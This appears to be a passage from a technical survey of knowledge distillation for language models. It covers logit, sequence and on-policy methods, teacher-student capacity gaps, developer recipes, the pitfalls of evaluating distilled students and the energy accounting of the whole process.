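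The other option is to store only part of the distribution. Lambert and Luccioni keep the teacher's 100 most likely tokens, which would take about 0.6 terabytes for a billion tokens of text. But dropping the less likely tokens and rescaling the rest makes the teacher look more confident than it was, and students trained this way tend to be overconfident. If only the top two of the three tokens above are kept, their probabilities rise from 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.78 and 0.22. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) instead draws tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities, so unlikely tokens are sometimes included and the stored probabilities are correct on average. It stores 12 values per position, whereas an earlier method that kept the top 5% would need 6,400 for Llama 3.

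### Sequence distillation

Kim and Rush introduced sequence distillation in 2016 for machine translation. The teacher translates the training sentences, and the student trains on the teacher's translations as if people had written them. The loss is the usual −Σ log q(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the prompt and y₍<ₜ₎ is the text before position t.

This needs only the teacher's answers, so it works with models available only through a paid service. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) does this with two large Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. It asks each for a brief solution and then for expansions of it, without using the model's weights, probabilities or hidden reasoning.

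Teacher-written text gives the student the same information as the teacher's probabilities, but with more noise. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that each token of this text is a random draw from the distribution that logit distillation would show in full. If the same context appeared a thousand times, the student could learn probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three possible tokens by counting. Long contexts almost never repeat, so the student usually sees one draw and has to generalise from similar cases. If the teacher always writes its most likely token instead of sampling, the student never sees the other two and learns to give the first a probability near 1.

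A student that trains only on its teacher's text is also not trained to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher would not have written, 87% of its 200-token answers will contain at least one such token. The student then has to continue from text unlike its training text, which makes another mistake more likely. Logit distillation has the same weakness when the training text comes from the teacher or from a fixed collection.

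### On-policy distillation

"Policy" is the word in reinforcement learning for a model's way of acting, and on-policy training uses the model's own output. The student answers a prompt. The teacher then reads the answer in a single forward pass and computes, at every position, the probabilities it would have given to the next token. The loss is

L = Σₜ KL( q(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) ‖ p(· | x, y₍<ₜ₎) )

averaged over answers y that the student wrote. The student's distribution q now comes first, so this is the reverse KL divergence. The version in logit distillation, with the teacher first, is the forward one.

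The full sum runs over the whole vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps only the student's 16 most likely tokens. An even lighter variant uses only the token the student generated and gives it a reward of log p(yₜ) − log q(yₜ), which is positive if the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student did. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) describes this variant as the most common in earlier work.

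The single-token reward is right on average but noisy. If the student assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the teacher assigns them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the reverse KL is 0.09. The reward is +0.34 when the student writes the first token, −0.41 for the second and −0.69 for the third, so it takes many samples to estimate the average of −0.09 accurately.

On-policy distillation takes more compute per training step because the student must first generate the text it learns from, one token at a time. Caching the teacher's scores doesn't help much, since the student's answers change as it improves and the teacher must score the new ones.

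*The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation as training in which the teacher is a copy of the student that has been given extra information, such as a correct solution or feedback from a test. The student learns to answer as though it had this information too, which can make it overconfident.

### What the direction of the divergence changes

A student that can copy its teacher exactly brings both divergences to zero. The direction matters when it cannot, which is the normal case for a small model. Suppose a teacher considers two continuations equally good and two others nearly impossible, and a student can manage only one of two rough approximations. (The figures below are for illustration.)

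| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | | |
| Spread student | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.60** | 1.27 |
| Concentrated student | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.57 | **0.62** |

Forward KL gives the spread student a lower loss than the concentrated student. It weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the concentrated student's loss is high because it gives only 0.01 to token B, which the teacher would write half the time. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, which gives the concentrated student the lower loss. Its low probability for B now adds almost nothing to its loss, while the spread student's loss rises because it sometimes writes C and D.

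Half the time, the spread student would generate text to which its teacher assigns almost no probability, while the concentrated student would generate sensible text with less variety. Developers therefore often prefer reverse KL for small students, at least for tasks where one good answer is enough.

### Comparing the three signals

| | Access to the teacher | Storage per token of text | Mismatch with the student's own writing |
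|---|---|---|---|
| Logit distillation | Probabilities for many tokens | About 300 kilobytes in full, 600 bytes for the top 100 | Large, if the text is fixed in advance |
| Sequence distillation | Text only | A few bytes | Large |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for text the student wrote | Little beyond the current batch | Small |

A team that can only buy answers from a commercial model usually has to use sequence distillation. A team that has the teacher's weights can use any of the three signals or combine them.

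### When the tokenizers differ

Matching the teacher's token probabilities can fail even when its weights are available, because model families use tokenizers that split text into different tokens. One might split "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able", and another into "unbeliev" and "able". The teacher's probability for "un" then has no counterpart in the student's vocabulary, so the KL sum cannot pair the two models' probabilities. Sequence distillation avoids this problem because the student's tokenizer can split the teacher's text again.

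Small differences in output size are easy to fix. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model has 262,208 output slots, and the 1-billion-parameter model has 262,144. *Inherited or Learned?* drops the 64 extra slots and rescales the teacher's remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

When the teacher's and student's vocabularies differ throughout, their probabilities must be compared over a common unit. One option is the whole answer. Each model splits the text into its own tokens and adds up their log-probabilities, and the two totals are comparable. But this gives a single score for hundreds of tokens, which is little help in locating where an answer went wrong. Another option is the byte. At the start of a token, the teacher's probability that the next byte is "b" is the sum of its probabilities for all tokens that begin with "b", and the student's is calculated the same way. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy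 Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) uses this method. It is simpler to choose a teacher from the student's own family, and most of the developers below do so.

### What developers report using

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* sets out a recipe for six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters.

1. Large Qwen3 models answer prompts in two modes, with and without written-out reasoning.
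2. The small model trains on those answers. This is sequence distillation, and it teaches basic reasoning and how to switch between the modes.
3. The small model then answers new prompts itself, in either mode.
4. A teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters scores the answers, and training brings the student's logits closer to the teacher's.

This order makes sense because scores on a student's own text are of little use until that text is reasonably good. According to the report, this training takes a tenth of the GPU hours of the four-stage process used for the largest models. The comparison covers only training after pre-training, and the teachers had to go through the four stages first.

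A small laboratory can follow the same pattern. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) distils a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 4-billion-parameter one. The student first trains on 20,000 teacher-written solutions, with forward KL and the ordinary loss weighted equally. It then generates four answers to each of 50,000 further prompts and trains on these answers with reverse KL alone.

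*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses distillation for another purpose, to merge skills.

1. The developer makes more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics and coding. Each goes through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in its own field.
2. A single student writes answers to prompts from all the fields.
3. The specialists score those answers, and the student minimises a weighted sum of its reverse KL divergences from them, with the relevant specialist as its guide on each kind of task.
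4. The sum runs over the full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

Storing that many numbers per position for every teacher would be impractical, so DeepSeek stores the output of each teacher's last layer before its conversion into logits. For a teacher as wide as the largest V4 model, this means 7,168 numbers per position, about 18 times fewer than the logits. By the rule of thumb for compute, rebuilding the logits from them adds about 2% to the compute for the teacher's forward pass. The system also saves half-written answers when a machine fails. Restarting them from scratch would favour short answers, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the student would learn to write shorter answers.

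In DeepSeek-V4, this replaced a final stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, and several developers have adopted similar schemes in 2026. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) merges twelve specialists and *Motif 3* (2026) merges seven. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra adds an earlier version of the student as another teacher, to protect skills that no specialist covers. In these cases the single combined model need not be smaller than the specialists, so a model reported to "use distillation" may cost no less per answer.

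Developers disagree about how much of the distribution to use. DeepSeek uses the full vocabulary, arguing that the single-token reward is so noisy that it often makes training unstable. Solar Open 2 also uses the full vocabulary. The Motif 3 team built software for the full vocabulary but then chose the single token. *MOPD* (2026) compared the single-token reward with a version that uses the few most likely tokens, on a 30-billion-parameter model whose teachers shared its origin, and the two training curves were nearly the same. The single-token reward, which takes less compute, may therefore be good enough when the teachers are closely related to the student.

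### How distillation fails

*MOPD* also replaced the mathematics teacher with a stronger outside model with 235 billion parameters. Training became unstable with both versions of the loss, which suggests that a stronger teacher can make training worse. The version using several tokens collapsed after about 18 steps.

*Distillation Traps and Guards* (Zhan, Jing and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, investigates the causes of such failures. The researchers paired small Gemma 3 and Qwen3 students with teachers from the same families, drew 16 answers per prompt from each model and measured the divergences between them.

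**Noise in low-probability tokens.** When the researchers measured divergence between student and teacher over the whole vocabulary, very common tokens such as "the" and the comma made up a disproportionate share of it. This imbalance disappeared when they counted only the likeliest few tokens at each position, probably because language models give common words a little probability everywhere. A student can therefore spend much of its training matching how unlikely "the" is in places where neither model would use it. Keeping only the top tokens removes this noise but makes the teacher look more certain than it is, so a developer has to test which problem is worse.

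**Off-policy instability.** Reverse KL needs text from the student. Using stored teacher text instead requires weighting each answer by the student's probability of writing it divided by the teacher's. This ratio is a product over all tokens, so small differences compound. If the student gives each of 500 tokens 0.9 times the teacher's probability, the weight is about 10⁻²³. Zhan and colleagues' estimates ranged from almost nothing to nearly 10¹¹, and some were negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. Leaving out the weights in effect turns the objective back into forward KL. A developer who wants reverse KL should therefore train on text the student generates.

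**Too large a gap between teacher and student.** A teacher may be good at writing its own answers and bad at judging a weaker model's. Zhan and colleagues took questions that the student had answered both rightly and wrongly, and checked which answer the teacher's scores favoured. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher favoured the wrong one on 36% of the easier mathematics questions and on 60% of the questions in a hard test of graduate-level knowledge. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher the figures were 35% and 66%, so size did not solve the problem. (The score adds up over all tokens, so an answer's length affects it as well.)

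Ordinary distillation had mixed results for the 1.7-billion-parameter student. On-policy training with reverse KL raised its score on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro from 30% to 46%, but lowered its score on the easier mathematics questions from 53% to 50%. Training with forward KL on fixed text lowered that mathematics score to 47%.

The researchers then retrained the 8-billion-parameter teacher in two ways, both of which rewarded correct answers. One version was also rewarded for staying close to a small model's way of writing. Its student reached 61% in mathematics, though part of that gain may have come from the teacher's own improvement, from 63% to 66%. The other version was rewarded for moving away from the small model's way of writing. It scored 65%, still slightly above the original teacher, but its student fell to 22%. A teacher's own benchmark score is therefore poor evidence of how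 well its student will perform.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the friendlier teachers had a smaller token-level divergence from the student and less often scored a wrong answer above a right one. In their table, only the second finding holds for both model families. With Gemma, the friendlier teacher's divergence was slightly larger than the original's on three of the four tests reported. With Qwen, the harmful teacher's divergence was almost the same as the original's, although its student collapsed. The friendlier teachers misranked answers less often than the originals on every test, and the harmful ones did so more often on all but one. Measuring this before training also takes little compute. It can be done by having the student answer some questions with known solutions several times and counting how often the teacher scores a wrong answer above a right one.

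Once training begins, the failures are visible in the text the student writes. The team studied questions that students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards, and found three patterns.

- The student writes fluent, confident falsehoods. Among 16 attempts at a question, one is often right while the majority answer is wrong.
- It reaches the right answer, starts to check it and changes to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89–95% of the time.
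- It repeats short phrases or drifts out of the required format, and seldom recovers within the same answer.

These examples all come from students of deliberately harmful teachers, so the problems may be milder in an ordinary run that goes wrong. They can occur without showing up in the training loss, particularly when the student learns from fixed text, because the loss measures how closely the student matches the teacher on that text. Reading a sample of the student's own long answers at regular intervals is a better safeguard.

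## How much capability the student keeps, and when distillation saves compute

A distillation run can avoid all of these failures and still be wasteful, if ordinary training would have made the small model just as good with less compute. Busbridge and colleagues set out to predict when that happens.

### The distillation scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. For ordinary training with N parameters and D tokens, the team used

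L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants fitted to the runs.

For distillation, the researchers trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. Teachers and students were trained on different parts of the collection, and the students learned from the teacher's probabilities alone. Some runs kept the teachers fixed and varied the students' size and number of training tokens, while others kept the students fixed and varied how each teacher's compute was split between size and data. Teachers of different sizes but equal loss produced students with nearly equal loss. This is probably because the teacher affects the student only through its probabilities, and the teacher's loss measures how well those probabilities fit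 real text.

The resulting law gives the student's loss, L_S, from the teacher's loss, L_T:

L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α′ + B/D_S^β′)^γ′

L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Everything after the plus sign is the amount by which the student's loss exceeds its teacher's. The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more tokens. A student with unlimited size and data would have exactly its teacher's loss, because it would copy the teacher perfectly, including its errors.

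The two middle factors grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to imitate. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but widens the shortfall. In a made-up example, if the teacher's loss falls from 2.40 to 2.30 while the shortfall widens from 0.20 to 0.35, the student's loss rises from 2.60 to 2.65. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. In the formula, it depends on the ratio of the teacher's loss, L_T, to the loss the student could have reached alone, L̃_S. Even a small teacher can therefore be too strong if it has trained for long enough.

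The law predicts the measured losses to within about 1%, which is a good fit but not precise enough to choose between options with nearly equal predicted losses. Because the shortfall is always positive, the formula cannot predict that a student will reach a lower loss than its teacher, although some students in the experiments did.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

A student trained without a teacher learns from real text and isn't limited by a teacher's errors, so it always catches up with a distilled student once it gets enough tokens or compute. This crossover comes later for larger students, so distillation's advantage ends sooner for very small models. Below the crossover, distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students.

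By the rule of thumb for compute, how much distillation saves depends heavily on whether the teacher's compute is counted. For example, a teacher with 32 billion parameters might be used to train a student with 1 billion on 1 billion tokens of text.

- Running the teacher forward: 2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 6.4 × 10¹⁹ operations
- Training the student: 6 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

The teacher accounts for more than ten times as much compute as the student, regardless of the number of tokens. The table shows the compute needed to produce one student in four situations, and how many tokens of ordinary training the same compute would allow.

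| Situation | Operations per student | Equivalent ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has already stored the teacher's probabilities | 6.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1 billion tokens |
| Ten students share one pass of the teacher | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 billion tokens |
| The teacher exists but serves one student | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 12 billion tokens |
| The developer trains the teacher for one student | 1.2 × 10²³ | 20 trillion tokens |

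The last row assumes 20 training tokens per parameter for the teacher. In the third row, distillation saves compute only if the student learns more from 1 billion tokens with the teacher's probabilities than from 12 billion tokens without them. Distillation may still be the right choice for a developer who doesn't have 12 billion tokens of suitable text.

A smaller teacher takes less compute to run. When Busbridge and colleagues counted all the compute the teacher used, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student. Beyond that size, training the teacher for longer was more efficient than making it larger.

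The experiments in Lu and Liu (2026), *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, can be used to check this reasoning. They trained 24 teachers, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and on six amounts of data, and used each to distil a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The baseline was the same student trained without a teacher, using the same data order and random seed. They measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on text like the training text and on text from other sources, and accuracy on 15 benchmarks. At their best, the 8-billion-parameter teachers improved the student's results on these three measures by 4.3%, 8.9% and 4.3% over the baseline.

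For comparison with those gains, Lu and Liu report that under ordinary training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved by about 8%, 11% and 4.5% when it trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 50 billion. By the rule of thumb, the extra tokens take 5.1 × 10²⁰ operations, less than the 8 × 10²⁰ needed to run the 8-billion-parameter teacher over the student's text. A developer with plenty of text would have done better to train without the teacher on twice as many tokens.

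### How strong the teacher should be

Lu and Liu also found a capacity gap. An 8-billion-parameter teacher improved the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3% if it had trained on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% if it had trained on 300 billion. On text like the training text, the teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement whatever the teacher's size, in agreement with the scaling law. On other text and on the benchmarks it did not, and some smaller teachers with a higher loss produced better students. The law is therefore a guide to loss on familiar text and a weaker one to usefulness. (The benchmark differences come to less than one percentage point of accuracy, and each is the best of six settings, so noise may explain part of them.)

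In on-policy distillation, small students can also do worse with larger teachers. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested all 25 teacher-student pairings of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained the teachers in mathematics by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. The smallest student reached 40.8% with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with the 7-billion one and 37.7% with the largest. The 14-billion-parameter student's score rose with teacher size, from 77.7% to 87.3%. Each figure is the peak of a single run.

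*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which Qwen2.5 students trained on teachers' worked solutions to mathematics problems. It also reported the students' scores before distillation, which the earlier study had left out. In most cases distillation had made the students worse. They had already learned to follow instructions and solve such problems, so the comparison of teachers mostly measured how much each one lowered the students' scores.

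The team then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently helped on 11 of them. On 8 of those 11, the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher. But where the teachers' scores were far apart, the stronger one produced an equal or better student, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more training examples. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets. Given these results, it seems worth checking that distillation helps at all before using compute to search for the ideal teacher.

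### Reasoning students against their teachers

The most impressive results come from students that train on long worked solutions. Wani and colleagues compared three such students made by DeepSeek with ordinary models of the same size. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2024 is a 30-problem mathematics competition. The last column shows what share of the gap between the ordinary model and the teacher each student closed.

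| Student | Test | Ordinary model | Distilled student | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | GPQA | 30.4 | 49.0 | 71.5 | 45% |
| Llama, 8 billion | AIME | 10.0 | 50.4 | 79.8 | 58% |
| Llama, 70 billion | GPQA | 46.7 | 65.2 | 71.5 | 75% |
| Llama, 70 billion | AIME | 22.5 | 70.0 | 79.8 | 83% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | GPQA | 62.0 | 61.1 | 81.0 | none |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | AIME | 76.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 65% |

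The larger Llama student kept more of its teacher's ability than the smaller one. But the ordinary Llama models had no training in long written-out reasoning, so those rows combine the benefit of this teacher with that of learning to reason at length. The ordinary Qwen3 model already reasoned at length, and distillation then helped in mathematics but not in science. Wani and colleagues list that model as undistilled, but Alibaba had already distilled it from larger models, so the two Qwen3 rows compare one distillation with another.

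*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison of two ways to train the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model: distillation from the much larger R1, and large-scale reinforcement learning without a teacher. The distilled model scored higher on AIME 2024 (72.6 to 47.0), GPQA Diamond (62.1 to 55.0) and a coding test (57.2 to 40.2). It still trailed R1 by about 7 points on AIME and 9 on GPQA. These are the developer's own figures, and they leave out the compute used to train R1, which itself learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

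The advantage seems to come more from the teacher's strength than from distillation itself. When Bao and colleagues used a teacher of the student's own size, the student's best score was within half a point of the score from reinforcement learning alone. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on a mathematics test from 62.6% to 74.8%, and training the original model on the improved model's correct answers raised the score to 74.2%.

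The length of a student's answers also affects how much compute it saves. In *Scale or Reason?*, Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) had one 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher answer the same prompts with and without written-out reasoning, and trained students of five sizes on each kind of answer. The table shows average scores for students of three of those sizes, trained with reasoning on general material.

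| Task | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 14 billion | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, multiple choice | 43.5 | 75.6 | 90.4 | 95.4 |
| General, open answer | 41.3 | 64.7 | 74.2 | 84.4 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 29.9 | 70.9 | 90.9 | 94.6 |
| Mathematics, open answer | 22.4 | 55.4 | 74.7 | 92.1 |

The largest student was within 5 points of its teacher on multiple choice but trailed by 10 and 17 points when it had to write its own answers. A developer could therefore report that the same model nearly matches its teacher or clearly does worse, depending on the test format they choose.

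On open mathematics questions, the 3-billion-parameter student with reasoning slightly outscored a 14-billion-parameter one without it (55.4 to 53.6). But reasoning made answers at least 7 times as long, so the smaller model would use about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per answer. Boizard and colleagues found that, at equal compute, larger students with short answers usually did as well or better, except on open-answer tasks with students of at least 7 billion parameters. Replacing a quarter of the short training answers with reasoning, and training on that quarter last, kept most of the benefit of reasoning.

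### Copying a style without the ability behind it

Early enthusiasm for distilled chatbots rested on human ratings. After ChatGPT appeared, several groups trained open models on its answers and claimed that they nearly matched it. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that claim by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models were no better than the models they started from.

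The raters had responded to style. After training, 98% of the imitation model's answers had an authoritative tone, up from 57%, and they used lists and summary paragraphs where ChatGPT did. One sample answer about a machine-learning method had ChatGPT's structure and confident tone but was completely wrong.

On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before imitation training, 15 after broad imitation and 27 after training on 6,000 synthetic questions of the same kind. ChatGPT scored 31. Narrow imitation worked much better than broad imitation, but the test counts only exact matches and the synthetic data taught the model to give very short answers, so some of the gain may come from the answer format.

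In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers should build better base models instead of imitating stronger ones. Results from later reasoning students overturn part of this conclusion, because these models made large gains in problem solving on tests with checkable answers, where a confident tone cannot affect the score. Their training data contain full worked solutions, unlike the conversations in the 2023 study. There are also more data. Wani and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's 800,000 examples total 600 million tokens, four times the largest set in the 2023 study. The later students also started from stronger base models.

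The warning about facts has held up better. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) compared versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on three recall tests. The version distilled from R1 consistently did worse than the version trained to reason by reinforcement learning, and in several cases worse than the original model. It would write "Wait" and then keep its first answer. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes small students that similarly imitated the form of reasoning, repeating themselves and rechecking until they ended without an answer.

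A student's performance on unfamiliar problems is harder to judge, because a higher average score can hide a loss on the hardest questions. Kim and colleagues separate accuracy, the chance of a right answer on one attempt, from capability, the chance of at least one right answer in many attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 200 tries has an accuracy of 0.5% on it but a 72% chance of solving it within 256 tries. When Kim's team trained a student only on solutions to problems it could already solve at least occasionally, its accuracy rose but its capability did not, and it became worse at the hardest questions. A student that DeepSeek distilled from R1 improved on both measures. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter R1 student solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts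 tested.

Researchers disagree about the reason. Kim and colleagues credit new knowledge in DeepSeek's data, while the 2025 study of the 7-billion-parameter student credits new patterns of reasoning. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) also proposes that long worked solutions help mainly through the structure of their reasoning, even when individual steps contain errors. Kim and colleagues' comparison can't settle the question, because DeepSeek's set was not restricted to problems the student could already solve. Both explanations fit the results so far, in which students readily learn a format, a way of working through problems or a narrow task, but do not learn a broad range of facts from a modest amount of fine-tuning.

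Narrow training can also make a student worse at other tasks. When Boizard and colleagues trained their smallest student on mathematical reasoning, it scored 8.2 on general open-answer tasks, while the same model trained on short answers to the same prompts scored 31.8. At 14 billion parameters, the difference was less than 2 points.

### Checking a claim that the student matches its teacher

A distilled student should be compared with a same-size baseline that starts from the same weights and trains on the same prompts, but with ordinary answers in place of the teacher's. To support a claim about saved compute, the baseline should also get as many operations as the student and the teacher's passes used combined. At a minimum, a report should include the student's score before distillation, since Kajitsuka and colleagues found that students often score lower afterward.

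**Held-out tasks.** Some tests should cover subjects and formats absent from the distillation prompts, including factual recall and open answers. They also need enough questions to support a claim that two models perform equally well. Wani and colleagues point out that the 8-billion-parameter student beat a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AIME 2024, by 86.0 to 85.7. That test has 30 problems, so the standard error on such a score is about 6 points. On GPQA, the larger model led by 10 points.

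If test questions have slipped into the training data, a student can score well by remembering them. When Kim and colleagues trained a model on its own correct answers, its score rose by 10.7 points on the questions it had trained on but by only 0.8 on new ones, which suggests how much leakage could inflate a score. A developer can search the prompts and the teacher's answers for overlap with the test, as Gudibande and colleagues did when they removed evaluation prompts that closely resembled their training data. Such searches miss reworded questions, and benchmark knowledge may also pass through text unrelated to the test. Problems written after both models finished training are safer. AIME 2024 was already public when DeepSeek made these students in 2025, so a newer competition would better test whether they match their teachers.

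## Counting the energy of the whole process

Distilled and federated models have a reputation for being greener than ordinary ones, and the figures cited for them can be correct even when the whole process uses more energy than ordinary training. Distilled models are considered greener because the student is small. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Barba Roque, Cruz and Panichella (2026) distilled a model that summarises computer code, and the student used up to 90% less energy on the same test. That figure excludes the energy used to make the student. Federated learning is often considered greener because it can run on low-power devices. In *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out that a small chip for portable devices draws 7.5 watts while training and a data-centre chip draws 250, and that phones need no industrial cooling. The comparison of watts doesn't account for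 how long each chip has to run.

### Where to draw the boundary

A full account of a distilled model's energy use covers training the teacher, running the teacher to produce the student's training material, training the student, evaluating it, serving it to users, and manufacturing the hardware. Studies include different stages. Barba Roque and colleagues measured only serving. Lambert and Luccioni measured every stage from producing the teacher's outputs to evaluating the student and estimated serving separately, but left out training the teacher and manufacturing the hardware. Attieh and colleagues, who studied machine translation, included teacher training and hardware manufacturing, but not the users' devices or the network.

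Training the teacher can use more energy than the rest of the process. The 32-billion-parameter teacher in the earlier compute example takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations to train. On chips that each draw 700 watts and sustain 400 trillion operations per second, training it would use roughly 60,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh). In Lambert and Luccioni's measurements, running a teacher of that size to produce training material for a student used about 11 kWh.

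Attieh and colleagues count a share of the teacher's training energy, between 0 and 1, toward the student. A share of 1 fits a teacher trained only for this student, and 1/K fits a teacher with K students. A share of 0 treats the teacher's training as already done, which is reasonable for a developer who downloads a published model. It is harder to defend in a claim about distillation in general, because somebody has to train the teachers. Even with a thousand students, each one's share of the 60,000 kWh would be 60 kWh.

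Carbon emissions also depend on the electricity supply and on the hardware. For each stage, Attieh and colleagues calculate

emissions = E × PUE × g + F × t / (L × u)

The first term is the emissions from electricity. E is the energy the chip uses, PUE (power usage effectiveness) accounts for the building's cooling and other overheads, and g is the local grid's emissions per kWh. The second term is the stage's share of the emissions from making the chip. F is the total emissions from making it, t is how long the stage occupies it, L is its lifetime, and u is the fraction of that lifetime in which it does useful work.

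The team's data centre is in Finland, where g is only 0.033 kilograms per kWh. The other values are a PUE of 1.24, 150 kilograms emitted in making each chip, a chip lifetime of five years, and chips that are busy 80% of the time in training and 20% in serving. For each busy hour, a chip that draws 300 watts emits 12 grams through electricity. Manufacturing adds 4 grams per busy hour in training and 17 in serving, where the chip is busy for fewer hours over its lifetime. On a grid with ten times the emissions, electricity would emit 123 grams, while the manufacturing figures would stay the same. Leaving out manufacturing therefore causes a much larger error on a clean grid with underused chips than on a dirty grid.

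### A 32-billion-parameter teacher and three sizes of student

Lambert and Luccioni fine-tuned students with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on a single H100, a common data-centre chip. The students and their 32-billion-parameter teacher all belong to OLMo-2, a family of fully open models. They trained each student in three ways: on the original answers in the data, with logit distillation from the teacher's 100 most likely tokens, and with sequence distillation. The data covered instruction following, mathematics and code. The researchers measured the H100's power draw twice a second, used software to estimate the CPUs' energy use, and ran each configuration two or three times. Their figures exclude the energy used in the models' earlier pre-training.

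The table gives the average energy in kWh. The totals also include small amounts for preparing the data and evaluating the student. Quality is the average share of the teacher's score that the student reached on five benchmarks, so 1 means equal to the teacher.

| Student | Training | Teacher's outputs | Student training | Total | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Ordinary | – | 6.30 | 7.00 | 0.69 |
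| 1 billion | Logit distillation | 11.00 | 5.20 | 16.90 | 0.70 |
| 1 billion | Sequence distillation | 10.60 | 5.35 | 16.65 | 0.71 |
| 7 billion | Ordinary | – | 18.45 | 19.50 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | Logit distillation | 11.00 | 16.35 | 28.40 | 0.78 |
| 7 billion | Sequence distillation | 10.60 | 16.60 | 28.25 | 0.79 |
| 13 billion | Ordinary | – | 33.15 | 34.60 | 0.99 |
| 13 billion | Logit distillation | 11.00 | 30.05 | 42.50 | 0.82 |
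| 13 billion | Sequence distillation | 10.60 | 28.65 | 40.70 | 0.85 |

At the two larger sizes, distillation used more energy and produced a worse model. At the smallest size, it used 2.4 times as much energy and improved quality by 0.01 or 0.02, with the gain coming entirely from one dialogue test. On the other four tests, the distilled students scored the same as the ordinary one or a point lower.

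At 7 billion parameters, the distilled models did worse mostly on knowledge and following instructions. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the ordinary model scored 69 and both distilled models scored 55. On school mathematics, the distilled models did slightly better, scoring 76 and 77 against the ordinary model's 74. This fits the earlier evidence that distilled models learn ways of solving problems more easily than they learn facts.

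Ordinary training may have done well partly because a teacher model wrote some of its data. The mathematics and code sets come from Open-R1, which collected solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The students given ordinary training were therefore partly learning from a larger and stronger model than the 32-billion-parameter teacher, and the 7.00 kWh includes none of the energy DeepSeek-R1 used to write those solutions. The experiment shows how much energy it takes to produce new teacher outputs when good answers already exist, which is a different situation from that of a developer who has prompts but no answers.

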